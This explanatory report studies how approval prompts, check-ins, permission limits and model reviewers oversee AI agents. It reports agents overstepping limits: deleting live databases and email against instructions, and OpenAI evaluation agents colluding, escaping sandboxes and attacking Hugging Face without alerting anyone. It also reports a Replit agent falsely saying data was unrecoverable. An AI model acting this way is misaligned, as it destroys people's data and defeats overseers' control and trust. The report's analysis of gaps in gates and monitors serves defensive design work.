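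Both base rates are specific to their settings. Nearly half of the calls on Anthropic's API were for software engineering, and an agent that answers customers' emails would take irreversible actions far more often. Claude also judged each call from its context and could not check whether a backup existed or whether the action was real or part of a test. OpenAI's rate would change with the limits of the sandbox.

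### Users approve commands but reject plans

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them, although it acknowledges that most requests are probably safe.

The approval rate alone can't distinguish careful users from careless ones. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. One user refuses all 10, plus 20 harmless requests that she would rather handle differently. Another refuses 30 harmless requests and approves everything dangerous. Both approve 97% of prompts. A high approval rate can also occur without boredom, since OpenAI's Auto-review, which is a model, approved 713 of the 720 requests in the snapshot, or 99%. The controlled test in which testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands is better evidence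 of inattention.

The 97% also covers only the prompts that users still receive. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% had either turned prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. A sizable minority let Codex run every command starting with "python" outside the sandbox, a permission broad enough to defeat most gates. One employee had a standing rule that let Codex start another copy of itself with no approvals.

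The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before the agent starts, so users can compare it with what they wanted. To judge a single command, they may have to work out what it does and how it fits into the task. Plans are also much rarer than commands, so users have more time to read each one.

This suggests asking about goals and methods at the start, when the user knows the answer. For example, Tang and colleagues found that the request had left out something important in 44% of the cases in which an agent misread the developer's intent. One agent built a page that loaded more results as the user scrolled, when the developer had wanted numbered pages. The developer could have corrected this in a plan before the agent wrote any code.

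Many users probably reject plans to refine them, which they would do even if every plan were safe. People who ask for a plan may also be more inclined to review it. The 39% figure therefore shows that users engage with plans, but it doesn't measure whether they would catch a hazard in one.

Approving a plan can't replace a gate on irreversible actions, because much of the important information emerges only after the plan is approved. For example, a reviewer might approve a plan to "delete unused volumes" without knowing which volumes the agent considers unused. The company could approve the general plan first, then approve a list of the volumes, with their owners and recent users, once the agent has found them. This would take two prompts regardless of the number of volumes, and a gate could still hold any deletion that wasn't on the approved list.

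### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared the outcomes of manual approval with those of auto mode's model reviewer. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 0 meant the action was fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

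Harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was also higher with manual approval at every other severity threshold that Anthropic tested.

Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the users and their work. Someone working on a live database may prefer to approve each command, and a mistake there can also do more damage. Some users in manual mode will also have had broad allow-rules, so the harmful command may have run without a request for approval. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules.

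The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if both modes were equally safe. For example, each mode could have the same number of sessions, including 63 seriously harmful ones. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be exactly 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode, so readers can't work out the risk of an ordinary session from this comparison.

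Using a model as the grader could favour auto mode, because the grader may miss the same kinds of harm as the reviewing model. If an agent deleted a volume that looked unused but held the finance team's only copies of the invoices, both models might classify the deletion as harmless. The pipeline might not even have flagged the session.

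## Incident reports and the triggers that were missing

Incident reports describe a single loss from beginning to end, which usage records of approvals and interruptions rarely do. Some reports give enough detail to work out which external trigger would have fired before the harm. In three of the cases below, users relied on written instructions that the agent did not follow.

### A deleted volume at PocketOS

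PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that an AI agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes in detail how it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone,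 apparently along with its backups.

Written rules were in place. When asked afterwards, the agent quoted one that forbade destructive commands in git, a version control program, unless the user explicitly requested them. The rule didn't literally cover the deletion, because the agent deleted the volume with a web request, but most people would have understood the point. Crane says the project also had its own safety rules.

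Railway had a safeguard against deletions, but it didn't cover the API that the agent used. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the company's dashboard, while a deletion through the API, the interface for other software, took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through the same API eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee confirmed that such deletions had no grace period.

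On Saturday, the day after the deletion, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When he published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab says Railway later recovered all the data. Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, but Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed and that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose.

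### A code freeze at Replit

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted a live database that held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The database belonged to SaaStr, a community for software companies.

SaaStr had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent about it eleven times in capital letters. The freeze existed only in the conversation, because Replit had no way to enforce one. SaaStr also hadn't realised that the development and live versions used the same database. When the agent's queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands on that database. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked", but its account contains no evidence of how the agent interpreted the empty results.

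The agent then claimed that recovery was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data by hand. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on the data.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, had been trying OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small test inbox for weeks. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she says the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. Chen's experiments show that this can happen, but Yue's account is the only evidence that it happened in this case.

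Her screenshots show the agent running one deletion command after another. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it "Do not do that", and by 6:03 she had sent two more orders to stop. The agent carried on, and she ran to the computer it was running on. One command was meant to move everything older than 15 February to the trash, except messages on a list to keep, so she may have been able to recover much of what the agent deleted.

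Reports said that Yue couldn't stop the agent remotely. The messages she sent didn't stop it, but OpenClaw did have a remote stop. Its harness ends a run when a message consists entirely of a recognised phrase. According to PC Gamer (2026), another user told Yue that the word "stop" alone would have worked. Her last message was "STOP OPENCLAW". Within about a day, OpenClaw (2026) had published a test version that recognised that phrase and "do not do that", which suggests that neither had worked before. All three of her orders are on the current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. By default, any other message sent during a run, such as "stop deleting my emails", steers the agent without ending the run.

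PC Gamer acknowledges that the whole episode may have been invented. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also relies on Yue's report. OpenClaw's quick change at least fits her account.

### A deleted website, and two weaker reports

Later that month, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how the agent ran a Terraform command that wiped out the systems behind another of his projects, the course platform DataTalks.Club. Terraform is a program that creates or removes whole sets of servers and databases. According to Fortune (2026), a set-up mistake on a new laptop had made the live systems look like duplicates that were safe to delete. The deletion had already begun when Grigorev noticed. The AI Incident Database lists the network, the database and its automated snapshots among the losses, which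 put two and a half years of data at risk. Amazon later restored a snapshot.

Terraform has a natural place for human approval between its "plan" command, which lists the changes it would make, and its "apply" command, which makes them. In *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), an online discussion of the incident, a reader quotes Grigorev as saying that he let Claude Code run both commands instead of reviewing the plan himself.

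Two reports from autumn 2026 are harder to rely on. In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* cites only that post for the story, and the developer has since deleted it.

In October, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* because the edited episodes had disappeared. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the episodes, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. TV4 first blamed a technical fault, then denied that an AI agent had acted independently, and finally attributed the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff and not to AI, according to The Insider's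 *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. "The human factor" could include an employee giving an agent too much access, but there may have been no agent. The backup failure is better established, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* considers it worse than the deletion. The raw footage survived, so the season can be edited again.

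### What the agents wrote afterwards

Crane presents his agent's explanation as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it had been given. Some of this is easy to confirm without the agent, since a log of its tool calls would show whether it looked up the volume before deleting it.

The PocketOS agent's confession that it guessed is weak evidence of what it considered before acting. When someone asks a model why it did something, the model writes a plausible answer using the conversation so far, and it may have no record of what led to the action. If the agent did consider whether the volume was shared with the live system, it had a doubt that a self-assessed trigger could in principle have used. But the confession would read the same if the possibility had never occurred to it, and then such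 a trigger would have had nothing to act on. What the agent wrote before it sent the request would be better evidence, though still not conclusive.

The other incidents give further reasons for caution. According to Gizmodo, Yue's agent said afterwards that it remembered her instruction not to delete anything without approval and had violated it. This doesn't fit easily with her explanation that compaction had removed the instruction. The agent may have found the instruction again in a saved file, or may simply have agreed with her accusation. Replit's agent falsely claimed to have destroyed every version of the database.

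### Which triggers would have fired

The table leaves out the television season because it isn't clear that an agent was involved. It assumes that software outside the model enforces each trigger. An asterisk marks a gate that would have prevented the harm only if the reviewer had refused approval.

| Incident | Confirmation gate | Check-in | Limit on permissions | Human-initiated review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
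| PocketOS | Yes*, on deleting a volume | Only by luck | Yes, with a token that can change only web domains | Too late: nine seconds |
| Replit | Yes*, on changing live data | Only by luck | Yes, if the agent cannot write to the live database | Unclear: SaaStr gives no duration |
| OpenClaw inbox | Yes*, on deleting email | Perhaps partway through | Yes, with read-only access to email | Yue stepped in after deletions had begun |
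| DataTalks.Club | Yes*, on removing live systems | Only by luck | Yes, with a key that cannot delete the database | Grigorev noticed after deletions had begun |
| 48,218 files | Yes*, on deleting many files | Only by luck | Partly, with a cap on the number of deletions | Unlikely in 103 seconds |

A gate on deletions would have fired in all five cases, but the reviewer might not have refused every time. Refusal was most likely in the Replit and OpenClaw cases, where Lemkin and Yue would have been the reviewers. Lemkin had already asked eleven times for no changes, and Yue had said that she wanted to decide for herself.

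At PocketOS, the request identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers. Crane recommends that the person approving a deletion type the volume's name, or approve it through a separate channel such as a text message, so that an agent can't complete the step. Typing the name would help if it made clear that the volume was live. A reviewer who saw only the identifier and knew the agent was working in staging could easily have made the mistake the agent described. It is most doubtful that an approval step would have helped in Grigorev's case, because he had a chance to read a list of changes and left it to the agent.

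Where the gate is placed also matters. A harness that checked for a tool called delete_volume would have missed the PocketOS deletion, because the agent requested it with a general-purpose command for sending web requests. A gate at Railway would have caught the deletion whatever command the agent used.

Permission limits would have prevented the first four losses without a reviewer, but they also block actions the user wants. An agent that can only read email can't tidy an inbox, even after the user has approved its suggestions. The September deletion is different because the files were part of the project the agent was working on, so a sandbox around the project would not have protected them. A cap of 100 deletions would have saved nearly all of them, but only if the operating system counted the files, because a single command can delete a whole folder.

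Check-ins do badly here partly because of which incidents make the news. If an agent has check-ins every 15 minutes, the chance that one falls within a given nine seconds is 1%, and within 103 seconds it is 11%. An earlier check-in might still have revealed that the PocketOS agent was looking for a token, or that the set-up on Grigorev's laptop was faulty. But an agent that spends a week rewriting the wrong part of a program is less likely to make the news than one that deletes a database in seconds. Check-ins are the best trigger for catching slow errors, so a collection of deletions makes them look less useful than they are.

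These cases also can't give a failure rate. Nobody knows how many volumes agents deleted correctly in the same months, or how many bad deletions an approval prompt prevented, since a refused command rarely leads to a public post. Those harmed wrote most of the accounts, often within hours or days and with good reason to be angry, and the companies that replied had reputations to protect. The right approval gate is also easy to pick after the harm has happened. The incidents can show that a particular safeguard was missing, but not how often it would have been needed or how many harmless actions it would have delayed.

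### What organisations changed afterwards

Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. A deletion still goes ahead unless someone cancels it, so the delay isn't an approval trigger, but it gives a person two days to step in, compared with the nine seconds PocketOS had. The customer has to notice in time, so Railway emails them a link for restoring the volume.

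The delay has caused some confusion. In the thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer, meirelon, saw that deleted volumes were still listed, concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. An agent might draw the same conclusion and look for another way to delete the data, so the reply to its request should say that the deletion is pending. In another thread, *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer couldn't reinstall a service because the old volume still counted towards a resource limit, and couldn't speed up the deletion. These complaints are evidence that the delay is in force, but there appear to be no published figures on how many deletions customers have reversed.

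Replit separated development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the live data but can't modify the live database. It can still change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach the live one when the user publishes a new version. Replit therefore flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. This step also depends on the reviewer, because if the agent renamed a table and the user doesn't confirm the rename, Replit drops the data. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

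The facts of a December 2025 outage at Amazon are in dispute. The outage affected a tool that customers of its cloud division use to track their costs. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let an AI coding tool use their permissions to make changes without the normally required approval from a second person. Amazon blames a misconfigured role, not AI, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool. It still added mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

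In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon now required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the story. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had introduced no new approval requirements and that only one of the outages behind the story involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A gate on the agent's tool calls would not have been triggered, because the agent only gave advice and a person made the change. Amazon also acknowledges that its systems let the engineering team's mistake spread too far. A limit on the engineers' own permissions might have prevented that spread.

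## How written rules miss risks their authors did not foresee

A gate on deletions would have triggered in all five agent incidents above, but deletion is an obvious danger to list. A gate can hold an action only if someone described it beforehand, and that description is just a proxy for harm.

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal theorist Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it doesn't serve its purpose. Lawmakers set a minimum driving age of sixteen to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but the rule also stops some careful fifteen-year-olds and lets some reckless adults drive. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog but doesn't cover bears. Schauer adds that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fail in circumstances its author could not have imagined.

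A confirmation gate that covers too many actions is a smaller problem than one that covers too few. The reviewer can approve a harmless deletion that the gate holds, but never gets a request for a harmful action that the gate doesn't cover.

Some needless prompts are also the price of not relying on the agent's judgement.

The alternative to a rule such as "hold every deletion" is a standard such as "hold anything the user would object to", which someone has to interpret in each case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, finds that rules usually take more work to write and standards take more work to apply. For an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls a day, this favours rules for common actions and standards for rare ones. Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A list of a thousand dangerous commands is more detailed than a list of ten,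 but someone still has to think of every entry beforehand.

### Five ways a trigger stays silent

The simplest failure occurs when an agent attempts an action that the rules don't list. In one case at Anthropic, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A model reviewing the agent's actions stopped it, but a rule requiring approval only for deletions and payments would not have applied.

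A permitted tool may also be able to do the same thing as a tool that requires approval. If a user allows every Python program so that the agent can run the project's tests without repeated prompts, the agent could also use Python to delete a bucket without the approval required for delete_bucket.

Such permissions are common. According to Anthropic, 5% of Claude Code's command-line users had an allow-rule for every shell command in June 2026, and another 43% had rules for script interpreters such as Python, which permit almost as much. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of the 49.5% who had written an allow-rule, so the total could be 48% of users or about 24%. Auto mode ignores the allow-rules that Anthropic knows to be this broad, but Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete", so a list of dangerous permissions can miss some, just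 as a list of dangerous actions can.

Whether a command is harmful can depend on facts that its text doesn't include. Sending code to a shared repository is routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public, though the command may be the same. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies to such cases the standard statistical result that no rule can separate harmful actions from harmless ones better than its information allows. If the text of the command is equally likely in both cases, a rule based only on the text must stop harmless actions at the same rate as harmful ones, so stopping 90% of leaks would mean stopping 90% of harmless transfers. Claude Code therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

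A sequence of steps can do harm even when the rules permit each one. Suppose the storage agent may delete any file that has a backup, and may also shorten how long the company keeps backups. It deletes last year's invoices, then, to save money, cuts the backup period from 90 days to one. Neither step alone would lose the invoices, but together they do. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for this problem that scores the whole run so far and can hold an action because of accumulated risk.

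A gate can control some sequences of actions just by keeping a record of earlier ones. Ray gives the example of a daily cap on the total that an agent may send to each recipient. But a gate that decides before each action can't enforce a requirement about the future, such as that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. It can't reverse a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm it. A company that wants a backup of every deleted file should therefore require the backup before the deletion.

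A rule can also start out right and become wrong later. The company might let the agent delete anything in a bucket whose name begins with "test" when those buckets hold only scratch files. A year later, the finance team puts its invoices in a bucket called test-exports. The rule still allows the same delete command, which now destroys the invoices.

### How well rules cover new cases

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested how well a set of written rules covers dangerous cases. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can make the harness ask for the user's approval (the response) before a transfer (the event) if the recipient isn't a verified family member (the condition).

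The researchers first wrote rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test. With these rules, an agent controlling a household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. This shows that the rule language can express useful rules, but the researchers didn't have to foresee the hazards, because they had the descriptions. The rules for an agent that ran code held back 333 programs, 58 of which the researchers judged harmless after inspecting them.

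Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. They gave it a description of each agent and its tools, three sample rules and, except for driving, a tenth of the risky cases. They tested its rules on the cases it hadn't seen.

| Agent | Risky cases in total | Rules written | Unseen risky cases stopped | What the rules missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs code | 750 | 25 | 87.26% | Sensitive files that the examples didn't name |
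| Controls a household robot | 250 | 10 | 95.56% or 70.96% | A lit candle; a kettle of wine on a stove |
| Drives a car | 8 | 6 | 62.5% | Traffic lights; speeding outside the fast lane |

The paper describes the robot's result in two conflicting ways. It gives a precision of 95.56% (the share of stopped actions that were dangerous) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of dangerous actions that the rules stopped). But it also describes 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which would make it the recall. It is therefore unclear whether the rules missed about 4% or about 29% of the dangerous cases. The paper gives no precision for code or driving.

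Many of the misses came from reading the examples or instructions too narrowly. In the code test, o1 often treated only the files and folders in its examples as sensitive and missed similar ones. Its rule about misplacing lit candles didn't check whether the robot was holding one. Its speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

Other rules were too broad. To prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, which also stopped the robot from watering a houseplant. The hand-written rule listed objects that could safely get wet and stopped the robot from pouring onto anything else, so nobody had to foresee specific hazards such as pouring onto a laptop. That rule alone prevented 96 of the 250 hazardous cases.

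These results show how well rules extend to new cases of a known kind, but not how well they cover a hazard their author never considered, because o1 knew which risks its rules should prevent. A harder test would withhold an entire category. The code benchmark has 25 categories, so a model could write rules for 24 and the researchers could test those rules on the last.

No published benchmark appears to withhold hazards from rule authors in this way. A related benchmark, *SafePyramid* (2026), tests whether monitoring models can apply unfamiliar policies to 1,000 conversations. The policies contain 61,699 distinct rules, including exceptions and conditions. However, it does not test whether an old rule covers a new danger, and it uses conversations instead of agents' actions.

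### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluation scored their work.

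The agents worked in sandboxes without ordinary internet access, but they could use a shared service to install software. OpenAI had tested the sandboxes but had not foreseen that agents would use the service to leave each other messages, or find previously unknown security flaws in it and get onto the internet. Together they achieved things that METR thinks even a long-running agent could not have done alone. A rule that considered each agent separately could have missed what they could do together.

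OpenAI did have warnings, though. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand the significance of these findings. Staff blocked a known route to greater access and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI approved restarting the experiments on 7 July. People had stopped the agents and reviewed the problem, but they made the decision to restart with incomplete information.

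OpenAI hadn't applied Auto-review, an approval check that might have stopped individual actions, to these evaluations, and it wasn't running the monitors that read agents' reasoning. When OpenAI later ran Auto-review on some of the recorded runs, it flagged many of the dangerous actions, but OpenAI doesn't report what share. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

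The agents' own doubts rarely stopped them. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none alerted anyone. One reasoned that it had no user to notify.

Some agents sought approval from each other instead of from a human. METR describes one that gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, received no answer and went ahead. According to OpenAI, another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent told it to. An approval rule therefore has to specify who may approve an action and what happens if nobody answers.

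### Refusing by default

A rule can require approval for every action outside a safe area instead of listing the risky ones. This works well against unlisted actions, as the hand-written pouring rule showed, but someone still has to decide what is safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their restricted sandboxes through a service that OpenAI had allowed them to use.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that some users, frustrated by the extra requests, give Codex full access, which removes all of the sandbox's protection. A slightly less restrictive sandbox may therefore protect users better if they are more likely to leave it on.

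Refusing actions by default is the best way to handle those that nobody listed, as long as the exceptions are narrow. It helps much less with a permitted action whose effects have changed, such as deleting files from a test bucket that now holds invoices.

### Triggers that ignore what the agent is doing

Another response is to add check-ins, which might have caught the Hugging Face agents in time. The first message on the agents' main message board appeared late on 8 July, and the first successful exploit against Hugging Face came more than two days later, on 11 July, so a daily check-in would have fallen between the two.

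METR says that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, however, so a reviewer could have read only a sample of their logs. If there were 30,000 agents and 1,200 used the message board, a random sample of 75 logs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one from those 1,200. But six hours after the first message, only 76 agents had posted, and a reviewer would then have needed nearly 1,200 logs for the same chance. Many logs were also extremely long, and METR had to rely on AI models to analyse most of the roughly 1,300 it received.

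A limit on reasoning might have been simpler. OpenAI says that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning were the main cause of the incident. 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. A limit could have paused many of these agents for review even if no one suspected a break-in, but it would also have interrupted legitimate attempts at hard problems, which the evaluation was meant to measure.

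These triggers are a good defence against unforeseen harm that develops slowly, though not against a sudden deletion.

### Revising the rules after an incident

An organisation can add a rule for each failure it discovers, but a narrow rule may block only the route agents used last time. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July and approved the restart on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

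OpenAI later broadened its rules. The company now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This doesn't require anyone to predict the next method of attack, although the monitor still has to detect that something is wrong.

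There is some evidence that revisions can help with new cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic examples of attacks that had got past auto mode's reviewer. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, and it caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, while missing about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

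Testing on new attacks gives better evidence than retesting on the original ones. But Apollo designed both sets, so the new attacks may have resembled the old ones more than an unforeseen danger would. Revision also can't prevent the first loss, and it depends on someone noticing that loss and telling the people who write the rules.

### Letting a model judge the unlisted cases

A model reviewer can apply a standard to actions that no rule describes. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to judge an action by what it would do, however the agent packages it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers the script's contents as well as the command that starts it. This helps with general tools such as Python, unless an allow-rule lets the command skip the review.

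Reviewer models can miss risks too. In the experiments on reviewers, models caught many clearly dangerous commands but did much worse when the user's consent was unclear. Ray's result about information also applies to reviewers. If the material a reviewer receives doesn't distinguish a shared volume from an unused one, a more capable model can't tell them apart either.

Ray points out that a reviewer's error rate on recorded actions may not predict its performance in use, because an agent may try something different after a refusal. The agent that couldn't upload its report tried a public website instead, and an agent might similarly look for another route after a refusal. A realistic test therefore has to let the agent continue after each refusal and count any harm it does later.

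A fixed rule is still safer for a few serious, known dangers. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled Auto-review into approving commands the user had not approved. Anthropic designed its reviewer never to approve some categories of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
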